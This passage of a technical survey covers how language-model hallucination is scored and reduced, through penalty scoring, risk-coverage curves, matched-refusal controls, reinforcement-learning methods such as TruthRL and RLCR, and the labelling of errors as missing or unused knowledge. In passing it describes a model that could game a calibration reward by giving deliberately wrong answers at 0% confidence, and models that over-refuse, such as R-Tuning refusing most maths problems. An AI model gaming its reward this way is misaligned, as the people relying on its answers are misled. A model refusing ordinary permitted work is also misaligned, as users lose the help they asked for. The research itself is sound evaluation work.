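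Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly (wrong answers, partially correct answers and refusals). The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. A model that answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly and the other 10 wrongly therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 1% of its answers are wrong.

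GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 16% correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest, or about 22% of all questions. If we leave out partially correct answers, about 56% of GPT-5's attempted answers were wrong, compared with 58% of Haiku's. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers because it attempted fewer questions, and its lower 26% rate does not mean that a user who got an answer from it was less likely to be misled.

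### Current standings

The latest results use a newer set of questions, which Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, introduced in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, which left 3,000. It now calls the index the Net Score. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists these leaders as of early November 2026.

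| Place | Net Score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% | Command A+, 14% |

Models have improved a great deal since Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score of 4.8. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but easier questions can't explain the rise, because most models score lower on the new set than on the old one.

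Each column has a different leader, and we can work out why from the published figures. Claude Fable 5.1 at its max setting answers 68% of the questions correctly and has a Net Score of 46, so it gets 22% wrong and has a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Carbon scores higher than Fable with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, but Fable would score higher with a penalty below about 0.5. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but isn't among the top three on Net Score, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly.

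Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate on the older set of questions, at 1%. This model is very small, so it probably can answer few of the questions correctly and refuses almost all of them. The hallucination rate also affects the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model that refused every question would get all 5 points for the second part, as many as a model would get in total for answering every question and getting half of them right.

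### Scoring methods A and B

The table shows these scores for methods A and B, the original model and a system that refuses every question. Scores with a penalty are in points per 100 questions.

| Score | Original | Method A | Method B | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong, refused | 400, 500, 100 | 340, 300, 360 | 550, 300, 150 | 0, 0, 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 34% | 55% | 0% |
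| Error rate | 50% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Attempted accuracy | 44% | 53% | 65% | – |
| F-score | 42% | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 83% | 45% | 67% | 0% |
| Correct minus wrong (t = 0.5) | −10 | +4 | +25 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | −110 | −56 | −35 | 0 |

Method B is at least as good as A on every score except the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate. A's 300 errors are 45% of the 660 questions it didn't answer correctly. B also makes 300 errors, but they are 67% of the 450 questions it didn't answer correctly, because B gets more questions right. If A refused another 60 of the questions it now gets right, its rate would fall to 42%. The rate can be useful for describing how a model behaves when it lacks an answer, but a team should not use it alone to choose between mitigations.

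Accuracy and the F-score have the opposite weakness. Both rank A below the original model, even though A gives 200 fewer wrong answers and only 60 fewer correct ones. A scores higher than the original model if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 0.3, since 200 × 0.3 = 60. B beats A at every penalty because it makes the same number of errors and gives more correct answers.

At t = 0.75, refusing every question scores higher than either method. Neither method gets three-quarters of its attempted answers right, so each loses more points for its errors than it gains for its correct answers. Either could still be useful, because it might score above zero if it refused more of its doubtful answers. Checking this requires results at several refusal thresholds, which the next section covers.

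### Choosing the penalty

The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on what people will use the answers for. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't set the size of the penalty.

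A team can set the penalty L by asking the people responsible for the product how many correct answers they would give up to avoid one error. For a quiz app, they might give up one correct answer to avoid two errors, so L = 0.5 and t = 0.33. For a tool that gives weight limits, they might give up 99 correct answers to avoid one error, so L = 99 and t = 0.99. A single penalty treats all errors alike, but overstating a weight limit is more dangerous than understating it. If errors differ greatly in severity, the team can give each kind its own penalty.

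Basing the penalty for wrong answers on user ratings could end up rewarding them. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (September 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people each saw 18 prepared question-and-answer pairs and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 answers were refusals. Correct answers and hallucinations together scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals, while correct answers scored only about 0.75 higher than hallucinations. If a refusal counts as zero, a hallucination is then worth roughly two-thirds as much as a correct answer, so a penalty based on these ratings would be negative.

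The participants had little reason to mind being misled, because they hadn't asked the questions themselves, didn't have to act on the answers, and didn't learn during the session which answers were false. Their ratings are therefore poor evidence about the harm of errors, and a team that judges a mitigation by user ratings may reject one that makes a model refuse for good reasons. The participants also rated the answers that the more cautious systems did give as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

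The value of a refusal can also depend on how often the system refuses. A refusal with a reason scored 1.91 when participants saw two refusals in 18 answers, but 1.41 when they saw four. A refusal without a reason scored about 1.2 in both cases. A score that gives every refusal the same value misses this effect, so the team should report the refusal rate alongside it.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, so the team should choose its main penalty before seeing the results and also report scores for several others, such as 0, 1, 3 and 9. The team can calculate all of these scores from the same counts of correct and wrong answers, unless the prompt states the penalty, as in an open-rubric test, which needs a new run for each penalty.

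### Objections to penalty scoring

Any penalty for wrong answers is arbitrary, including the penalty of zero that accuracy uses, which few people would choose for medical advice. A fixed penalty can also tempt developers to tune refusals to one threshold. Testing at several stated penalties reduces this risk because the model has to adjust its refusals to each one.

Open rubrics tell a model how sure it should be before answering, but real users rarely do. Kalai and colleagues accept this and note that closed-rubric tests are closer to ordinary use. A model could refuse sensibly when the prompt mentions a 75% threshold but still guess freely when a user simply asks a question. It could also judge its own uncertainty well but handle the numerical instruction badly. The main test of a mitigation for a consumer chatbot should therefore use ordinary questions, with an open-rubric test to check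 whether the system can adjust its refusals.

Penalty scoring can also make a useless system look good. Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that refused every question would have come fourth among their 36 models. They say such extreme refusal is rare in practice, since even the model that refused most attempted 42% of the questions. That is reassuring for models on sale, but less so for an experimental mitigation, which could easily cause far more refusals. The team testing a mitigation can guard against this by setting in advance a minimum number of correct answers, or a maximum share of the original model's correct answers that the mitigation may lose.

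Some researchers don't penalize wrong answers. They ask the model to state its confidence in each answer and measure calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches the share of correct answers. Kalai and colleagues object that a model that gave only wrong answers, with 0% confidence in each, would be perfectly calibrated. Stated confidence is useful to people who read it, but some users will ignore low confidence and act on the answer.

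Finally, three labels can't capture everything an answer expresses. "I would guess 1947" and "It was 1947" get the same score, although the first suggests that the user should check. Kalai and colleagues say they deliberately kept the labels simple and that future tests should account for such wording. Until then, a team that uses penalties should retain the hedge labels in its grading rules.

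## Comparing methods at the same error rate

When a model attaches a confidence score to each answer, its error rate depends on how many of its least confident answers are withheld. Withholding more of them lowers coverage, which is the share of questions answered. Plotting the error rate of the remaining answers against coverage gives an error-coverage curve, which most researchers call a risk-coverage curve. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to classify.

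Suppose a model gives ten answers. Ranked from most to least confident, they are C C W C C W C W W W, where C means correct and W means wrong.

| Answers given | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 33% | 29% | 38% | 44% | 50% |

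If the model answers all ten questions, 50% of its answers are wrong. If it refuses the three it is least sure of, 29% of the other seven are wrong, and if it answers only four, 25% are wrong. Random refusals would leave the share at about 50% however many there were, so the gap between the curve and a flat line at 50% measures how much the confidence scores help. The left end of the curve, where the model answers few questions, is noisy even when the test has hundreds of questions, because each point there is based on so few answers.

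A model's error rate can be plotted as a curve against its coverage, the share of questions it answers. A stricter refusal threshold moves the model to another point on the same curve, while a real improvement lowers the curve, so that fewer answers are wrong at the same coverage. A single point can't show which of these happened. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%. But the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

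### Calibration and discrimination

The curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that has 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which answers to refuse. Conversely, a model that was often wrong, but had 99% confidence in all its correct answers and 98% in all its wrong ones, would be badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 98.5% would remove every error.

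The second model has discrimination, which is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. The ten answers above include five correct and five wrong ones, which makes 25 correct-wrong pairs. The first two correct answers rank above all five wrong ones, the next two above four, and the last above three. That is 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 21 pairs in the right order, so AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84.

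AUROC summarizes the whole ranking, so two methods with the same AUROC can have different error rates at the refusal rate a team cares about. Suppose two methods rank ten answers from most to least confident, with C for correct and W for wrong. The rankings W C C C C C W W W W and C C C C W W W W W C both have an AUROC of 0.80. If only the top four answers are given, 25% are wrong under the first ranking and none under the second. If the top six are given, 17% are wrong under the first and 33% under the second. Yona and colleagues therefore advise researchers to plot the whole curve and not to rely on AUROC, and especially not on calibration error.

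### Moving along the curve

Yona and colleagues think many claimed reductions come from a changed refusal threshold, which only moves a model along the curve it already had. They base this judgement on an argument rather than a count of papers. Models are often well calibrated but still poor at separating their correct answers from their wrong ones, so a method that removes most errors by refusal has to remove many correct answers too.

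Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to show how many correct answers are lost when errors are reduced. Confidence scores tended to be high for correct answers and low for wrong ones, with an overlap that imitated published confidence profiles. The researchers then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors from 25% to 5% of all questions required discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

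At an AUROC of 0.71, the model goes from 75 correct and 25 wrong answers per 100 questions to about 36 correct and 5 wrong, and refuses 59. Getting down to 5 wrong answers by refusing at random would remove 80% of the correct answers, so the confidence scores do help. But those 5 wrong answers are 5% of all questions and about 12% of the answers users still get. To get wrong answers down to 5% of the answers given, this simulated model would lose more than 95% of its correct answers.

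These losses come from simulated scores, not measurements of a real model. They depend on the shape of those scores, and the two rankings above show that models with the same AUROC can have different losses. Yona and colleagues did collect measured AUROC values from other studies, and most were between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy, which checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. None of these values is near 0.95, so a substantial loss is likely even if its exact size is uncertain.

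The results for VeriFY, the self-checking method from *Do I Really Know?*, show that single points can be hard to compare. On Gemma-2-9B, VeriFY gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than self-consistency, so it was better at that point no matter how the two are weighted. On Llama-3.1-8B, VeriFY's higher Hallucination F1 is weaker evidence that it is better, because self-consistency was much stricter. Self-consistency got 58.4% right and 2.1% wrong, while VeriFY got 75.8% right and 9.7% wrong.

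A crude way to make self-consistency less strict is to use it on a random subset of the questions and the original model on the rest. With the right split, this matches VeriFY's 75.8% correct answers but gives about 12.4% wrong answers, which is more than VeriFY gives. Requiring less agreement between the repeated answers would probably work better than random mixing, and might work better than VeriFY. Testing this requires the full curve of correct against wrong answers for self-consistency.

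### Could a better signal remove the trade-off?

Some researchers think that models contain a much better signal of truth than current methods can read, and that better probes would detect it. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether its answer is right. Yona and colleagues think looking for this signal is worthwhile but doubt that a single representation of truth covers the many rare facts.

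A better signal can lower the curve without any change to the model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares the average probability of the words in an answer with self-verification, in which the same model checks its own answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with at most 10% of its answers allowed to be wrong, Qwen-7B could answer only 0.9% of the questions using average probability and 46.3% using self-verification. The gain was much smaller on TruthfulQA. At 80% coverage, self-verification reduced the share of wrong answers from 44.4% to 39.5%, but summing the log-probabilities of the words instead of averaging them gave a lower share, 37.5%. The large gain on ARC-Challenge may therefore be due as much to the weak baseline as to self-verification.

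Signals that depend on training often transfer badly to new kinds of questions. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a full language model to predict whether another model's answers to maths problems were right. Its AUROC was 0.78 on maths but only 0.55 on other kinds of questions. A simple probe's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.53. These results come from one small model, and better probes may generalize. For now, an evaluator should assume that a probe works only on questions like those it was trained on, until tests on other kinds show otherwise.

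### The matched-refusal control

When a method makes a model refuse more often, the decisive test is to compare it with the original model refusing equally often. The team ranks the original model's answers by that model's confidence, removes the least confident ones until both systems have the same number of refusals, and compares the errors. Both systems then give the same number of answers, so the one with fewer errors also has more correct answers.

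Method A from the earlier sections refused 360 of 1,000 questions. The original model gave 400 correct and 500 wrong answers and refused 100, so it has to refuse another 260 to match. The number of errors left then depends on the model's discrimination. The table assumes that the confidence scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
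|---|---|---|---|
| Original, extra refusals at random | 284 | 356 | 360 |
| Original, AUROC 0.65 | 324 | 316 | 360 |
| Original, AUROC 0.71 | 340 | 300 | 360 |
| Original, AUROC 0.79 | 360 | 280 | 360 |
| Method A | 340 | 300 | 360 |

A simple threshold on the original model's confidence matches method A exactly if that confidence has an AUROC of 0.71, which is near the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues collected. If the AUROC reaches 0.79, the threshold gives 20 more correct answers and 20 fewer errors than A. Method A looked selective compared with random refusals, but it may well have added nothing. Even without this test, we can tell that method B moved the curve, because it gave 550 correct answers and the original model can't give more than 400, however many questions it refuses.

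Random refusal is an easy baseline to beat. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tests models that flag harmful content, compares refusing the least confident half of the items with refusing a random half. Refusing by confidence did better for all six models. With Qwen2.5-32B, for example, 4.4% of the remaining verdicts were wrong, compared with 13.6% after random refusal. Flagging harmful content is a different task from answering factual questions, but it would be odd to credit a mitigation for beating random refusal when an ordinary confidence score does so easily.

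The control is only as good as the confidence signal the team gives the original model. The team should try several signals, including one based on repeated sampling if the mitigation also makes extra calls, and a probe if the mitigation had labelled training data. A plain instruction to refuse when unsure is also worth trying, because it can fail on different questions than a threshold does. In a small 50-item test in *Hallucination as Misclassification*, such an instruction made GPT-4o decline 10% of the answerable questions. A threshold on a score of how well the evidence supported each answer made it decline none of them, but GPT-4o still hallucinated on 70% of the items with conflicting evidence.

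If the method refuses less often than the original model, the team can run the original with an instruction to guess, which extends its curve to full coverage. Drawing a separate curve for each subject also helps, because a system can lower its overall error rate just by refusing a hard subject altogether. In *Safety-Flag* the difference was small. At 50% coverage, 8.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts were wrong with one ranking across all the benchmarks, and 9.7% with a separate ranking for each.

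### Choosing the threshold and bounding the errors

A team that picks a threshold by its error rate should use questions outside the test. In the ten-answer example, the best-looking threshold falls after the second answer, where no answers are wrong, but two correct answers are little evidence that the model is always right at that level of confidence. The team can match the number of refusals on the test questions themselves, because doing so doesn't require the answer key. Choosing the best of several confidence signals does require the key, so the team should use separate data for that too.

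Some applications need a threshold above which the share of wrong answers almost certainly stays below a limit. Suppose 200 answers to separate calibration questions lie above a threshold, and 10 of them are wrong. The observed share is 5%, but the true share could be higher. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, about 8.3% here, is the true share at which a sample of 200 would contain 10 or fewer errors only 5% of the time. Bounds calculated this way fall below the true share at most 5% of the time.

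Even with no errors, getting such a bound down to 5% takes at least 59 answers, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05.

The calculation is valid only if the team fixed the threshold in advance. A team that tries ten thresholds and picks one afterwards has ten chances to get a low error rate by luck. The standard remedy is to divide the allowed 5% chance of failure by the number of thresholds, which leaves 0.5% for each bound. The bound for 10 errors in 200 then rises to about 10.4%. The team can choose the threshold that refuses the fewest questions among those whose bound is below the limit.

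Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, applied this procedure to a task on misquoted Qur'anic verses and hadiths. Their system compared seven sets of model outputs and abstained when they disagreed too much. When it abstained on 44% of the items, 94% of its verdicts on the rest were right.

A bound of this kind holds only for new questions that resemble the calibration questions. If a threshold was certified on questions about sport and politics, the bound is not guaranteed to hold for questions about medicine. Meeting an error limit is also not evidence that a method has fixed the model's tendency to hallucinate, because a model with any useful confidence signal can often meet the limit by refusing enough questions.

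### Training that rewards admitting ignorance

Reinforcement learning makes a model try out answers and strengthens the behaviour that earns more reward. If only correct answers earn reward, the model learns to guess. Several teams have therefore added a reward for refusing to answer or for stating confidence honestly.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. It trained them on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's averages over the four sets. The "accuracy only" version received −1 for both refusals and wrong answers.

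| Setting and training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, original | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Closed-book, accuracy only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Closed-book, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With retrieval, original | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With retrieval, accuracy only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With retrieval, TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

In the closed-book setting, TruthRL removed more than half of the errors and lost hardly any correct answers, which is far better than random refusals would do. Wei, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model better recognizing what it knows. But TruthRL includes training for accuracy, which also produced more correct answers when used alone. Some of the errors may therefore have disappeared because the model got better at answering, rather than at choosing when to refuse.

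Zhang and colleagues tested this with the matched-refusal control. They split the change in errors into parts that a team can read off a before-and-after table. If the original model answers every question, then:

errors after = errors before − (answers corrected − answers broken) − wrong answers refused

The term in brackets shows whether the model answers better. To measure how well it chooses which questions to refuse, Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of refused questions that the original model had got wrong. They compared this share only at equal coverage because it normally falls as a model refuses more.

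The tests used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of closed-book questions. Besides TruthRL, they covered R-Tuning, which trains a model on examples to say "I don't know" to questions it can't answer, and UCPO, a newer reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the reward for refusing during training. The table shows the share of attempted answers that were wrong, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set. Within each row, all systems refused equally often.

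| Method | The method itself | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

On average, R-Tuning and UCPO raised the refusal rate and did worse than the original model with a threshold on its own confidence. R-Tuning can also hurt performance on other tasks. When Wei, Yang and colleagues tested their R-Tuning model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it refused 91.3% of them, while the original model got 83.0% right.

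TruthRL improved the curve by more than four percentage points on average, but the gain came from better answers rather than better-chosen refusals. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL refused and 84.6% of those refused using semantic entropy. If Zhang and colleagues had used only the average probability of the words as their confidence signal, the second figure would have been 59.5%, and TruthRL would have looked far better at choosing its refusals than it was.

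The last column of the table shows Zhang and colleagues' own proposal, which trains the model for accuracy alone and uses a probe to decide what to refuse. Across 27 comparisons with three versions of TruthRL, which differ in their reward for refusing, the proposal won 17 and led by 1.5 points on average. That lead comes entirely from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. The proposal was slightly worse on the other two models, so the two approaches look about equal overall. TruthRL needs no separate probe or repeated samples when it answers, but the probe has an adjustable threshold. Retraining TruthRL with a different reward for refusing moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings, although Wei, Yang and colleagues had seen refusals range from 15.4% to 33.7% on CRAG with retrieval.

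Damani and colleagues reward honest confidence instead of refusals. Their method, RLCR, makes the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The expected reward is highest, at p², when q equals p. The model therefore gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. Damani and colleagues point out that a reward for calibration alone can lead a model to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence, which get a reward of zero under RLCR.

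On a modified version of HotpotQA, RLCR reduced calibration error to 0.03, from 0.37 under ordinary accuracy training. But its stated confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones no better than the accuracy-trained model's answer probabilities did (AUROC 0.69 compared with 0.72). Its accuracy was also slightly lower (62.1% compared with 63.0%), so there is no sign that RLCR improved the trade-off between errors and refusals on this task. On six other sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.68 compared with 0.60, and its accuracy was 56.2% compared with 53.9%. That points to a real improvement on unfamiliar questions, though a comparison of errors at equal refusal rates would be better evidence.

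Work from 2026 mostly tries to fit refusals to the question or the user. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a reward for search agents that is larger for refusing questions the model is unlikely to get right, with a correction when the model refuses too much or too little overall.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to follow a target in the prompt, such as "at least 90% of your answers should be right". The penalty for a wrong answer rises with the target, by the same formula as in penalty scoring. The paper traces the failure of an earlier attempt to the usual training algorithm, which takes several responses to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half are refusals. With a penalty of 1 the rewards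 are −1 and 0, and with a penalty of 9 they are −9 and 0, but after the division both pairs become −1 and +1. The size of the penalty is lost, so the model can't learn that a stricter target calls for more refusals.

He and colleagues left out the division and scaled down the largest rewards as training went on. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's refusal rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 68% to 81%. TruthRL's results hardly changed with the target.

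This gives useful control over the position on the curve, but the curve itself barely moved. On a larger model, He and colleagues compared their method with RLCR plus a threshold on the model's stated confidence. Their method did slightly better when they pooled all questions and slightly worse when they weighted each benchmark equally. The new training did not add knowledge either, since accuracy without refusals stayed about the same as after ordinary accuracy training.

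Setting a target accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the model will reach it. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests rare facts, the larger model could answer only 8.3% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points.

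## Separating missing knowledge from knowledge the model fails to use

If a model answers only one in twelve questions about rare facts correctly, as He and colleagues' larger model did on SimpleQA Verified, it may never have learned the other facts, or it may have learned many of them but fail to produce them. Refusing to answer avoids an error in both cases, but the other remedies differ.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) gives the example of Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that never learned this fact can't reliably name the band, however a user words the question. It needs an outside source or more training, and without either it should refuse to answer. But a model may be able to say where Oasis first played and still fail to name the band that first played at the Boardwalk. In that case, rewording the question, having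 the model write out its reasoning or changing the decoding method may be enough to get the right answer.

A missing-knowledge error is a wrong answer to a question that the model can't answer correctly under any tested wording or setting. If the model answers the question correctly under another wording or setting, the wrong answer is an unused-knowledge error. A team that confuses the two may pay for a search system to supply facts the model already has, or spend months writing prompts to draw out facts it lacks.

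Each model needs its own labels, because models have learned different facts. Calderon and colleagues estimate that the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family had not stored 85% of the 2,150 Wikipedia facts they tested, compared with 23% for the largest. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) builds a separate set of labelled errors for each model it tests and finds that the sets differ. A general list of facts that models don't know is therefore of little use. The team should label its own model's errors before applying the mitigation.

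### Labelling errors by rewording the question

Kim and colleagues (October 2026) label errors by asking the same question in many ways. They use the original wording first, and vary three things only if the model answers incorrectly.

1. They reword the question in up to 30 ways that keep its meaning and add no hints.
2. They combine each wording with three instructions that ask for a short answer and nothing else. In a second version of the test, a fourth instruction tells the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.
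3. They run each combination under five decoding settings, one at temperature zero and four with different amounts of randomness.

With 30 rewordings, this comes to 450 combinations per question, or 600 with the fourth instruction. The label depends on all the answers together.

| What the model does across all combinations | Label |
|---|---|
| Gives at least one correct answer | Semantic illusion |
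| Never answers correctly, but expresses uncertainty at least once | Expressed uncertainty |
| Always gives a wrong answer and never expresses uncertainty | Confabulation |

A semantic illusion is an error in which the model fails to use knowledge it has, while a confabulation is an error caused by missing knowledge. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

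Suppose a model wrongly says that KING-TV was the first US station to show *To Serve and Protect*. If it gives the correct answer, KVOS-TV, to at least one rewording of the question, its error is a semantic illusion. If it never gives the correct answer but says "I don't know" at least once, the question counts as expressed uncertainty. If it names a wrong station every time, the error is a confabulation.

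Trying more wordings of a question can change a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because a correct answer still counts if the model fails on later wordings. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on the share of knowledge that prompting can't elicit.

They also checked whether the rewordings gave the answer away, by comparing the probability the model assigned to the correct answer under each rewording and under the original wording. The average difference was close to zero, both for questions the model sometimes got right and for those it never got right.

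The labels become fairly stable at about ten rewordings. Kim and colleagues compared labels based on fewer rewordings with those based on all 30, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa reached about 0.8 at ten rewordings. Given how common each label was, that means roughly nine labels in ten matched. Changing the decoding setting affected the labels less than the wording of the answers. Llama's answers were word-for-word the same in only 34% of comparisons between settings, but the labels agreed in 85%.

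They recommend about ten rewordings, with little or no randomness in decoding. A team should also plot how its own labels change as it adds rewordings, since ten may not be enough for other questions or models.

### What the audit and the re-test found

Few papers make this distinction. Kim and colleagues classified 91 papers on hallucination in text from five leading conferences. According to their list, 48 treat outside knowledge or retraining as at least partly necessary to reduce errors, but only 7 of those 48 tested whether the errors persist when the prompt changes. Some of the others had little reason to run this test, for example because they only introduce a benchmark.

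Researchers seem to care about this distinction. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 19 named the availability of knowledge as one of the most important ways to categorize hallucinations. All but one said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, though only four said their own work did so.

Kim and colleagues then re-tested 14 published methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Some of the methods only detect hallucinations, while others also try to correct them. The table gives average results for the methods that rely on a measure of uncertainty. The detectors give each answer a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that look more like hallucinations.

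| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, answer-only instructions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, "I don't know" also allowed | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Mean detector score, answer-only | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Mean detector score, "I don't know" also allowed | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed by detectors, answer-only | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
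| Missed by detectors, "I don't know" also allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected once detected, answer-only | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Corrected once detected, "I don't know" also allowed | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The two sets of instructions affect only the labels. The methods always saw just the original question.

Of the errors they detected, methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of those caused by unused knowledge but only 3.9% of those caused by missing knowledge. This difference is expected because measuring a model's uncertainty gives it no new facts. Both percentages exclude errors the methods missed, so the methods corrected a smaller share of all errors.

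Methods that add outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the missing-knowledge errors they detected, a much higher share than the other groups of methods did. They still corrected unused-knowledge errors more often than missing-knowledge errors. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often doesn't contain the missing fact. These methods also flagged all three kinds of error at similar rates, so they fetched outside material even when the model could have answered without it.

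These results come from two fairly small models and a handful of methods per group, and the methods within a group often differed widely. For instance, the detectors' miss rates had standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, so the small differences between them mean little. The gap in corrections is much larger than the spread, and it appeared in both models.

### What "expressed uncertainty" covers

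The detectors gave their highest scores to expressions of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues see this as a fault, because under their narrow definition a model that admits ignorance isn't hallucinating. They warn that a detector can look good just by flagging replies that already tell the user to be careful.

That is a good reason to report such replies separately, but the label describes the question, not the reply the detector checked. Suppose the model confidently answers "KING-TV" to the original question, gets every rewording wrong too, and once says "I don't know". The question then counts as expressed uncertainty, but the user received a false answer with no hedge, so a detector is right to flag it.

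The same rule explains why confabulations fall from 36% to 4% of errors when the fourth instruction allows "I don't know". Expressed uncertainty rises from 2% to 32%. The model's answers to the original questions are unchanged, so the errors are only labeled differently and hallucinations haven't decreased. The result does show that, when the instructions allow it, the model answers "I don't know" at least once for most of the questions it can't answer. A prompt that allows refusals might prevent many of these errors, but it might also make the model refuse questions it could answer.

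The remaining 4% are errors on questions that the model never answers correctly and never expresses doubt about, even when it is allowed to answer "I don't know". Detectors missed about half of these errors.

A team testing a mitigation already labels each reply to the original question as correct, wrong or refused, and notes any hedge. It should separately record how the model responds to other wordings and instructions. If the model gives a confident wrong answer and never gets the question right under any wording or instruction, the team can then still classify the error as missing knowledge, and note that the model can answer "I don't know" when the prompt invites it to.

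### Is the result circular?

Kim and colleagues define confabulations as errors that no change of prompt or decoding corrects. A critic could object that the re-test is circular, because this definition guarantees that prompting and decoding methods will fail on them. Kim and colleagues reply that they used the rewordings only to make the labels. They did not give the methods the rewordings or the labels, and the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything, such as those that change how the model picks words.

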